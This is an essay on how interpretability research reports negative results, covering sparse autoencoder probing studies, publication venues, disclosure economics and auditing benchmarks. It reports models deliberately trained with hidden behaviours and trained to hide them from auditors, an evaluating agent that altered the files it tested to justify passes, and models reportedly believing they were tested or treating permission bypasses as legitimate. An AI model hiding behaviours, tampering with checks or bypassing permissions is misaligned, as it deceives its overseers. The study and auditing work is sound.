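In May 2024, ten months before Smith's team published its report, Casper set out what still had to be shown about SAEs. By March 2025, Farrell and colleagues had published negative results on using SAEs to remove knowledge from models, and Wu and colleagues had published negative results on using them to steer models. Smith's team cited both studies. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), the first version of Peng and colleagues' position paper, traces the pessimism about SAEs to Wu's study and the probing study. The pessimism had other sources too. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Lee Sharkey's group abandoned SAEs for theoretical reasons and turned to decomposing a model's weights.

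But the outside critics and the team behind the March report overlapped. Two members of the Google DeepMind team had co-written the probing study, so the team's first clearly negative finding on SAE probes dates from February 2025, not March. Nanda had also put his name to an August 2024 post arguing that SAE latents are not the basic units researchers had hoped for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, developed the point in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE on the first one's latents and found, for example, that a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

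A team that reports a failure after its critics do deserves less credit for candour, though the order hardly affects how believable the finding is, since the critics' work supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid team would report a failure nobody else has noticed 80 per cent of the time and a secretive team 10 per cent. The candid team is then eight times as likely to report it. Once outsiders have published the same failure, staying silent no longer hides it, and the chances might rise to 90 and 50 per cent. The candid team is now less than twice as likely to report the failure, so a report is weaker evidence of candour.

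This discount applies more to the team's general message, that SAEs often lose to simple baselines, than to what the team added. Kantamneni and colleagues had said they could not rule out that SAEs were useful for other tasks. The Google DeepMind team went further and said, though no critic had forced it to, that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and that the team itself would work less on them.

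A team also should not lose credit merely for being later than a sceptic. Someone who doubts every new method will be early about each failure but will also wrongly doubt the methods that work. Casper, who made dated forecasts, was an exception. Most readers would want a team to wait for its own experiment before changing its mind.

### Why retraction is a poor yardstick

Comparing this delay with the time from publication to retraction in other sciences is misleading, whether the chosen starting date makes interpretability teams look good or bad. A retraction withdraws a paper that was wrong when it appeared, often after a journal has investigated it. The Google DeepMind team only revised a hope about what the method would be good for, which required neither a journal's consent nor proof of error.

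The reversal of the early probing results after four months is a closer match, because the same people withdrew a favourable verdict on the same question. But they had made the original claim in an informal post, which they replaced with a fuller study, so they had no published paper to retract.

Retraction times cover only papers that were eventually retracted, so an error that nobody corrects can't raise the average. The intervals for interpretability have the same weakness, because a team that quietly stops using a method never appears in a table of delays, however long it has known that the method fails.

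## Judging the place of publication and outside checks

Smith and colleagues published their March 2025 report, which they described as a list of "snippets", as a forum post because they did not think its contents were a good fit for a paper. Besides the experiment on harmful intent, it covered ways of training SAEs on chat data, a weakness in the usual way of scoring automatically written labels, and a new training penalty for latents that are active too often. No journal or conference had assessed any of this, and the published text still contained "TODO" notes.

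Many readers would trust such a document less than a conference paper. How much less they should trust it depends on the checks each kind of publication requires before and after it appears.

### What each venue checks

A preprint is a paper that researchers post on a public server without waiting for peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the paper to specialists, called referees, who criticise it and recommend whether to accept it. The leading venues in machine learning are conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

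| Venue | Who checks the work first | Who criticises it later | What can easily go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The authors and anyone they ask | Any reader, in public below the post | Code, data and whatever no reader happens to notice |
| Laboratory blog | Colleagues in the laboratory | Outsiders, usually somewhere else | Claims that depend on data only the laboratory has |
| Preprint | Moderators, who look at subject and form | Other researchers, in their own papers or online | Most of what a referee would ask about |
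| Peer-reviewed paper | Assigned referees, whom the authors have to answer | Other researchers, in later papers | Whether the code runs and gives the published numbers |

Even referees mostly read the paper without running its code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Story is Not the Science* that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code when authors share it. The workload has also grown. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, received 1,420 papers in 2013 and 21,575 in 2025.

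Outsiders can't always test results that a lab publishes on its own blog. In October 2024, Anthropic published its biology result, in which SAEs had a slight advantage, on its interpretability site. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why their own results were so different. Anthropic's researchers had used a single dataset, and it might have been one of the few on which SAE probes win, but Kantamneni's team couldn't check without access to it. The team also suspected the baseline, because Anthropic's researchers had given the ordinary probe the highest value that each neuron reached anywhere in the text. That method suits SAE latents, but the team found it works poorly on raw activations.

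### Why a forum suits a small negative result

Referees judge whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is right. A report that an existing tool performed worse than a standard one is therefore at a disadvantage, and a collection of loosely related findings has little chance of acceptance. On a forum, a team can give each finding the length it deserves, as Google DeepMind did in its first progress update in April 2024. Posting on a forum is also faster than publishing at a conference. Kantamneni's preprint came out in February 2025, but the conference that accepted the paper took place in July.

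Readers get such findings early because the authors have checked them less. One reader of the March report questioned the new penalty for frequently active latents, since some of those latents might reflect real structure in the model and splitting them up could take the SAE further from the model's own concepts. An author replied that this was quite plausible, and that the team would probably have tested the penalty more if it had been continuing with SAE work. The harmful-intent experiment had received much more attention than the penalty, so readers shouldn't give every snippet in the post the same weight.

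The post also drew criticism from Marks, who objected to the team's interpretation of its probing result. Marks was as well qualified as any referee a conference could have found, and anyone can read the exchange.

But nobody had assigned him to the job, and the other comments vary in quality. One reader corrected a figure caption that misplaced one of the plots. Another withdrew part of an objection after noticing that he had skipped the passage that addressed it, and a third advertised an unrelated project. The commenter who suggested testing whether SAEs help predict a model's refusals asked the team what it thought, and seems never to have received an answer. Authors risk very little by ignoring a commenter, whereas ignoring a referee can lead to rejection. Authors don't have to share their code to post on a forum either, and no particular reader was responsible for checking the scores.

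### From a hopeful forum post to a conference paper

Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues first reported their probing study in the encouraging forum post of November 2024, then in the preprint and the ICML paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a second forum post that accompanied the preprint, they called their results "now substantially more negative".

They wanted to know whether someone who already has several good classifiers gains anything by adding SAE probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines, all trained on raw activations, were:

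- logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe;
- logistic regression on only the main directions in which the activations vary;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the most similar training examples;
- boosted decision trees;
- small neural networks.

For each task, the team picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. It then added the SAE probes to the methods it could choose from, picked again and compared the two test scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The team would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test score would fall from 0.89 to 0.87.

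This procedure prevents researchers from choosing the winner with hindsight, as Kantamneni and Engels did at first. They took the best test score, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the wins had probably been luck.

| Condition | What the team varied | Outcome for SAE probes |
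|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing (balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples) | Picked for 14 of 113 tasks; average test score fell slightly |
| Little data | Number of training examples, from 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful gain on average |
| Unbalanced classes | Share of positive examples, from 5 to 95 per cent | No meaningful gain on average |
| Wrong labels | Share of training labels flipped, from 0 to 50 per cent | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
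| Changed test data | Eight tasks, for example with translated prompts or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last condition is the closest to the Google DeepMind experiment, and here the team found a cause for one failure. The task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Smith's team could only list possible reasons for its own loss on unfamiliar data.

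One result does favour SAEs. The team found a latent that responded to ungrammatical text and disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equal overall. But the team later found that logistic regression could also expose the bad labels.

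The authors themselves seem to have made the changes that reversed the verdict. They built stronger baselines, including one that could use the whole text and took away most of the SAE probes' apparent gains. Nanda, the senior author, suggested running an ordinary probe over a large body of text to see what it responded to, which revealed misleading patterns that the first authors had thought only SAEs could find. They did all of this before releasing the preprint. The abstract Kantamneni and colleagues published at ICML is essentially the same as the preprint's. The referees may have improved details deeper in the paper, but the peer-reviewed version in July reached the same conclusion as the February preprint.

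The preprint also had inconsistencies. In one passage, the team writes that removing latents from a probe raised the probe's score on unfamiliar data by 0.077, then concludes that the task needed those latents, which only makes sense if the score fell.

A forum reader also raised an objection that any referee might have made. The team had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but some concepts may be clear only in another layer. That would hurt a probe that uses a few latents more than a linear probe, which can combine many weak clues. Someone replying in the thread conceded that the choice favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

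### Shared authors and shared SAEs

The probing study and the Google DeepMind report share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Both studied layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though one team used the base model and the other the chat version. Both also used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Smith's team trained further. A defect specific to Gemma Scope could have caused both failures, but the repeat on Llama makes this less likely because it used SAEs from a different collection.

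Peer review does not remove this kind of dependence. Studies by people with no connection to either team are more useful here.

### Checks by other groups

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested SAEs at steering in *AxBench* (2025), another ICML paper. None of its eight authors worked on the probing study or the Google DeepMind report. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), *AxBench* found that steering with SAEs worked worse than both prompting and a method called difference in means. That method makes a steering vector for weddings, for example, by subtracting the model's average activations on other texts from its average on texts about weddings. Steering is a different task from probing, so *AxBench* does not repeat the harmful-intent experiment, but it does support the wider claim that SAEs often lose to simple baselines.

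The six researchers who wrote *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also had no part in those studies. They had proposed their own SAE design in 2025, so they were hardly opponents of the method. Besides running tests on artificial data, they checked whether the usual benchmarks can distinguish a properly trained SAE from a partly random one. They made three partly random versions. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values throughout training. The second let training move each direction only a limited way from its random start. The third fixed at random the part of the SAE that determines when each latent is active.

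The best random versions came very close to trained SAEs:

| Benchmark | Best random version | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well a language model's labels predict when latents are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the editing test, for example, a researcher tries to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. If a mostly random SAE works about as well for this as a trained one, a good score is weak evidence that the trained SAE has found the model's real concepts.

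The headline claim changed from version to version. In the February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers wrote that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true concepts in artificial data, and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. In the ICML abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the figure became 7 to 9 per cent for three of the four designs, and the conclusion was only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The fourth design, called TopK, had done clearly better, and the first headline left it out. (On real activations TopK lost this advantage, and its random versions stayed close to the trained one.)

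The revised preprint keeps the old abstract, but in the conclusion the researchers call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Anyone who reads only the abstract will miss that the researchers have since narrowed their claim. Referees may have prompted the change, but the published versions don't record whose idea it was.

Both abstracts also say that the random versions "match" trained SAEs, which is generous to the random versions. In an appendix, the researchers report 30 comparisons on each benchmark across two language models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 on probing and 20 of the 30 on editing. Many of these comparisons used weaker random versions than those in the headline result. But on another layer of the same model, one trained SAE scored 0.813 on probing, while the best random version scored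 0.736.

Chanin tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. The tests checked whether a measure gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether better SAEs score higher on artificial data for which the true concepts are known. Two measures failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell during training. One of them ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true concepts, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

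The most reliable measure was the one that other researchers had adapted from Kantamneni's 113 datasets for SAEBench, a shared tool. Its scores for the same SAE varied by only about 0.2 per cent between runs, while one setting of the least stable measure varied by 23 per cent. This checks the study's test more thoroughly than most referees could, but it does not check the study's conclusion, because Chanin compared SAEs with one another and not with linear probes.

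The audit also weakens a secondary finding by Kantamneni's team, which compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no significant improvement in probing. Chanin found that even the best measure was poor at separating close variants of one design, so Kantamneni's team could have missed modest progress. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso similarly call benchmarks based on real language models too noisy to show which design changes are improvements.

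Chanin co-wrote SAEBench with Nanda, Marks, Conmy, Karvonen and others, and so is not a complete outsider. The audit is partly another self-reported negative result, this time about a benchmark.

### What running the code finds

Bai and colleagues examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, each with its code. AI agents had produced 20 and people had written the other 10. The team built another AI agent that compared the claims with the evidence, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results, and tested whether the findings held for new models or data. Three of the paper's authors assessed the same projects with the same checklists, one person per project.

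The human judges recorded 87 failures. The agent found 67 of those and 51 more, and missed 20.

Anyone who read only the write-up would have missed some of the faults. One AI-generated report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluating agent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The report did not mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples. A human-written project described an analysis of activations and a test against attacks, but its repository contained no code for either. Another included a notebook file that would not open.

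The figure of 51 needs careful interpretation. The human judges had also tried to run the code, so the agent did not outdo them simply by executing programs. The agent made three attempts at each evaluation, and a failure on any attempt counted, so it had more chances to find fault than a person who judged once.

A separate test gives a fairer measure of what running the code adds. The team gave one version of the agent only the final report, and let another see the code without running it. Average agreement with the human judges dropped from above 80 per cent to about 45. The restricted agents were too harsh and tended to fail work that the full agent passed. A reader without the code may therefore doubt sound results as well as accept faulty ones.

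The study included only ten human-written projects, too few to show how common such faults are in published interpretability papers. In early runs, the agent sometimes altered the files it was supposed to be testing so that it could justify a pass. It also missed errors that people caught, such as a value of 0.13 that came from a single translation task when it should have been an average over the full task.

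### What the venue adds once others can check the work

A reader who can see the code, the data and a successful replication has little need to know where the work was published. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of forum findings of a certain kind are correct, compared with 75 per cent of those in conference papers. An outside group then repeats each experiment with new data, and 90 per cent of the correct findings pass this test, as do 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Among the findings that pass, about 96 per cent of those from forums and 98 per cent of those from conference papers would be correct.

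| | Forum finding | Conference finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is correct before the test | 60% | 75% |
| After a successful replication | 96% | 98% |
| After a failed replication | 14% | 24% |

A gap of 15 points shrinks to 2 once the finding has passed an outside check on new data. The new data matter because a group that only reran the original code would repeat any mistake in the design, so a wrong finding would pass much more often.

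Replication cannot settle what a loss on unfamiliar data implies about SAEs, or whether the field has over-invested in them. For claims like these, a reader needs to know that informed critics have responded. ICML assigns reviewers and expects authors to answer their criticisms. Marks responded to the March report without being assigned to it, but the report came from a well-known team, and a post by unknown researchers might have received no response.

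Acceptance at a conference would have added little reason to believe the report's scores, because referees, like other outsiders, could not have rerun the full comparison without Google's internal chat data. If the team released its code and separate scores for the public prompts, outsiders could check most of the experiment.

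## Looking for what was left out and what the team did next

Other researchers can repeat an experiment only if they know it took place. When a laboratory may have left some tests out of its report, readers have to decide what to infer if a test isn't mentioned.

### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981 when silence should count against someone, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. In a simple example, sellers have goods that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with goods above 50 would do better to prove their quality. The remaining goods would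 then average 25, which gives sellers with goods above 25 a reason to do the same. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality.

This reasoning assumes buyers know that every seller has something to reveal. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that half of 100 sellers don't know the quality of their own goods and can't prove their ignorance. Their goods average 50, which keeps up the price buyers will pay a silent seller, so informed sellers with poor goods can hide among them. With the same range of quality, informed sellers disclose if their goods are above about 41 and otherwise stay silent. The silent group then contains 50 ignorant sellers, whose goods average 50, and about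 21 informed ones, whose goods average 21. Together they average 41, so buyers pay 41 and no seller has a reason to act differently. Informed sellers can hide less when outsiders are surer that they have information. If 90 of the 100 sellers were informed, for example, the cut-off would fall to about 24.

Interpretability mostly resembles Dye's market, because outsiders seldom know whether a company compared its method with a simple baseline. They therefore can't conclude from a missing comparison that the method did badly. A team may also leave a failure unpublished only because writing it up would take weeks and the team has more interesting things to do. But sometimes outsiders know that a team has the data and could run the comparison in an afternoon. If the team still doesn't report one, it is either hiding a failure or didn't care to look.

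People often judge silence too leniently, even when they should take it as strong evidence of bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a game to test how people interpret silence. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more for a high one. Since the second player knew that the first had seen the number, they should have taken silence to mean a 1.

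In practice, the informed players showed high numbers and withheld low ones. The more they expected to get away with it, the more they withheld, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of interpretability research rarely get that feedback, because they don't find out later what a laboratory withheld.

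### How much stays in the file drawer

Researchers call unpublished results, most of them negative, the file drawer. Leaving them out distorts the published record. In an invented example, a laboratory runs 100 tests of its methods and 60 fail. It publishes 30 per cent of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes, so failures make up only a third of its published results.

| | Run | Published | Unpublished |
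|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Successes | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | 91% |

Only a third of the published tests are failures, but there are 18 of them, which might make the laboratory look unusually frank. A second laboratory whose methods fail a third of the time, and which publishes everything, would have the same public record. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know how many tests each laboratory ran.

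*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, which had a record of every experiment it ran. Researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish strong results than null ones, and 60 points more likely to write them up. As Lee (2026) recounts in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, they never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Most of the missing results therefore disappeared before any journal could reject them. A forum that welcomes negative findings removes one obstacle, but researchers still have to write up their null results.

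Machine learning seems to have the same problem. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93 per cent of them, researchers claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability, where laboratories don't publish lists of the experiments they run.

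Lee argues that language models have made reports of failures more valuable. When people had to find and read every report themselves, searching for someone else's failed attempt could take longer than trying again, so it was reasonable to leave failures unpublished. A language model can now search many such reports quickly. Lee also suspects that models trained mostly on published successes learn to predict success, and that models used as reviewers will miss flawed work if their training data contained little of it.

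Lee acknowledges not having tested these ideas. One proposed experiment would give language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success. If Lee is right, the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

The point about searching is convincing without an experiment, and it matters most for small failures. When the Google DeepMind team reported in 2024 that a trick for reviving dead latents didn't work well, it may have saved someone else a week. However, the benefit goes to other researchers, including competitors, while the team that failed has to write the report. Lee acknowledges that the paper doesn't address competitive risk or the extra work, which are probably the main reasons a company wouldn't publish a failure.

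Lee would not publish everything, and distinguishes sound experiments with a negative outcome, failures of method, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. CHIVE belongs mostly with the sound experiments, since the team tried many settings before accepting the result. The loss on harmful intent is harder to place, because Smith and colleagues couldn't say how much of it was due to badly trained SAEs. Both results are worth publishing, but the one on harmful intent is easier to misread.

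### AuditBench and the wording of a bad result

A team can also publish every number and still influence what readers remember. AuditBench is a useful example because Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and agent, and reported how every tool did on every model. They left little out, so a reader can focus on checking how they described the results.

The team trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Another slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled each behaviour in two separate ways, with example conversations and with 40,000 invented documents that described it.

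The team then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder way used conversations in which the model had confessed, rewritten so that it revealed nothing. The stronger way also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The team made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. One of the 13 tool configurations only let the agent chat with the model, and each of the other 12 added one tool. The agent did 16 runs per model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

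In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37 per cent for the agent that could only chat, and above 50 per cent for the best black-box tools. In a revised version of the paper, the figures are 35.5 per cent for the chat-only agent and 58.0 per cent for the best tool.

With the three best tools, a second model wrote many varied inputs for the model under investigation. One of these tools also had that model write the user's side of a conversation. The version that praised Anthropic researchers kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool helped with that behaviour.

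Five of the 12 extra tools were white-box. Three were SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The other two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and one to push it towards confessing. The table shows how the five performed on average, compared with chatting alone.

| How the team trained the models | White-box tools on average | Best black-box tool |
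|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confession | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Conversations, milder training | About the same as chat alone, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

White-box tools clearly helped only on the models in the first row, which were the easiest to audit, and the gain might be smaller on new models. The team tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, and its counts for individual behaviours show that it kept those 12 in the results. Six of them were among the 14 models in the first row. This doesn't change the ranking, because the black-box tools' scores may have benefited in the same way.

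The behaviour that best showed the value of SAEs was one the team had also used for tuning. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose active latents included some about AI governance. In the March blog post, the team presented this as a case where a single tool made the difference. The team was franker in the revised paper, adding that SAEs were "not uniquely effective here", since the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

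A commenter on the forum version of the post thought the team had missed its own main finding. The team had used prompts to extract confessions and then trained against them, so the training targeted black-box attacks. One would expect it to hurt black-box tools more than white-box ones. It didn't, and the commenter placed this outcome in the worst tenth of what they had expected. They called it a "meaningful negative update" on using this kind of interpretability for auditing, meaning that people should have less confidence in it. They added that the paper did not convey this because its discussion never addressed the surprise.

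The revised figures support the commenter's reading of the experiment. On models trained with documents, the stronger training lowered the best black-box tool's score by only 4 points. The white-box tools fell from 6.7 points above chat alone to 3.5 points below it.

The complaint about the wording is right about the discussion but too harsh on the paper as a whole. In the results section of the revised version, Sheshadri and colleagues state in bold type that white-box tools do worse than the best black-box ones. They also write that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, and that steering for honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The wording is milder in the abstract, where they write that white-box tools "can be helpful", although the agent does best with black-box tools. It is milder still in the discussion, where the summary mentions only that white-box tools can complement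 ordinary prompting on some models. The other points in the discussion concern the benefits of using agents, the need for varied test models and the work of making tools usable.

The abstract and the discussion don't mention that white-box tools made the agent slightly worse, on average, on half of the models. The March 2025 report on SAEs had the opposite fault, with a summary harsher than its results section. In both cases the results section is the better guide. The first paper's mild wording may not be a sign of reluctance, because the team set out to present a benchmark rather than judge interpretability.

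But the team also offers an explanation that doesn't fault the tools, a "tool-to-agent gap" in which a tool produces good evidence and the agent fails to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE latents pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. If this gap is the main problem, a more capable agent should get more out of the same tools.

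The gap is real, but it affected black-box tools too. For instance, the agent had summaries that plainly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and it mistook this for flattery. CHIVE also gives some reason to doubt that a better agent would be enough, since its agents were much stronger than Haiku 4.5 and white-box tools did not help them on a different task. Rerunning AuditBench with a stronger agent would test this more directly.

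Another forum user agreed with the commenter but wanted to limit the conclusion to current methods. Researchers have explored only a small part of what one could do with a model's internals, so the result counts mostly against the tools in the benchmark and the idea that the field has made much progress. The same user accepted that it also counts somewhat against looking for new white-box tools, because people had already tried hard with little success. This conclusion seems about as strong as the result supports. Anyone can test it by trying a new tool on the same models, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does so with one new white-box method and one new black-box method.

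### Whether Anthropic took its own advice

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Anthropic's new white-box tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which CHIVE later tested. The tool consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

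Agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. AuditBench's white-box tools mostly lacked this kind of success, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests built around a single kind of training can create false confidence. In August, some of the tool's creators reported in the CHIVE paper that it gave no benefit on a different task. A company determined to protect the tool would probably not have let them publish that so soon.

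Anthropic had also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings by other methods, such as varying the prompt. These checks help establish whether a finding is true, but not whether the tool was needed to reach it. To test that, someone has to read the transcript without the tool and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

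Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack this comparison, and they explain why the omission matters. The cards contain claims about what a model believed, for instance that it saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise. That would mean the belief caused the behavior, and CHIVE gives little reason to trust these tools to identify causes.

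Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools only as "suggestive evidence". They would like researchers to confirm such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, though they admit a clean experiment is often hard to design. They also suggest that future investigations separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

A team following this advice might replace "the model viewed the bypass as legitimate" with a longer, less comforting account. It would report that the tool's output described the bypass as legitimate, whether a second model given only the transcript gave the same description, and that nobody had tested whether the model would have held back if it had not viewed the bypass that way.

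The transcript comparison would take Anthropic little effort, because it has the transcripts and many models that can read them. Its own researchers also gave it a public reminder in August 2026. In Dye's terms, outsiders can now be fairly sure that the company could produce the information. A card that still omits the comparison deserves less charity than one published before CHIVE.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, eleven days after CHIVE, and much of its text was probably finished by the time CHIVE appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a fairer test because it came out on 22 September, though a month after CHIVE is still a short time.

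Readers can score these cards by counting how many of the case studies that rely on a white-box tool include a transcript-only comparison, and how many support their causal claims with an experiment or at least attach a caution. The same count for a card from before August gives a baseline. If the next few cards do no better, Anthropic will have published a warning and ignored it. Without such a count, CHIVE earns the company credit for giving the warning but not for acting on it.

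Anthropic did weaken one important claim in the first of these cards, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It kept the new rating for Opus 5.5. The company was evidently willing to make a prominent claim about its own products less favourable. However, it attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change isn't evidence of whether it trusts its interpretability tools any less.

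### What Google DeepMind did with SAEs

The Google DeepMind team was more definite about what it would do next. In March 2025 it announced that it would do less fundamental SAE research and more work on comparing related models, on models trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length.

The papers its members published afterwards broadly fit this. The AuditBench paper cites five that Nanda co-wrote after the March report. One describes training models to misbehave so that others could study them, and another describes attempts to extract secrets from models by black-box and white-box methods. Two are about ways of comparing related models, and the fifth is about steering models that recognise tests. None has SAEs in its title, unlike most of Nanda's forum posts from the second half of 2024. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026),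 one of the five, again reports that simple methods are competitive, this time in an area the team had chosen to move into.

This sample is small, and it is biased because Sheshadri and colleagues picked papers relevant to auditing and had no reason to cite work on training SAEs. It shows that the team started the work it said it would start, but it is weaker evidence that the team cut back on the work it said it would do less of.

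In December 2025, the same month the team admitted "tactical errors" over SAEs, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. The collection also includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to imitate the computation inside a layer instead of copying its activations. Training such a collection takes a great deal of computing power, so the release seems at first to contradict the team's view that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs.

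The release is consistent with the March report, though, in which the team promised less research on SAEs themselves, such as new designs and training methods, but still recommended using them for exploration. Exploring newer models this way requires SAEs trained on those models, and few university groups could afford to train a whole collection. The release also let researchers who disagreed with the team look for successes it had not found.

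The release is harder to explain if the March report meant that SAEs were worthless, because a team that believed this would have had little reason to build more of them. Building more fits the milder view that SAEs are useful for discovery but unlikely to transform the field, which is close to what the team wrote at the time.

It also somewhat weakens the earlier argument that dropping a method is better evidence of failure than admitting to one. The team gave up its main research programme on SAEs, but Google DeepMind kept supplying them, so the team gave up less than the word "pivot" suggests. Still, a set of tools for other people to use contradicts the March report much less clearly than a stream of new SAE designs from the same team would have, with no promising result to explain the return.

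## Healthy field or selective candour

Google DeepMind's later conduct mostly matched what it had announced, but one team can't show how a whole field behaves. Interpretability may be a healthy field whose researchers correct their mistakes in public. They may instead be selectively candid, admitting failures that do them little harm and keeping quiet about damaging ones. Or they may be honest but have such weak standards of proof that they keep having to take back what they believed.

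### Open worry and public reversals

Some good evidence supports the hopeful reading, that the field is healthy. People who had promoted SAEs published negative results about them, Marks and Nanda debated those results publicly, and priorities changed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which had outperformed SAEs, the technique his team spent most of 2024 on.

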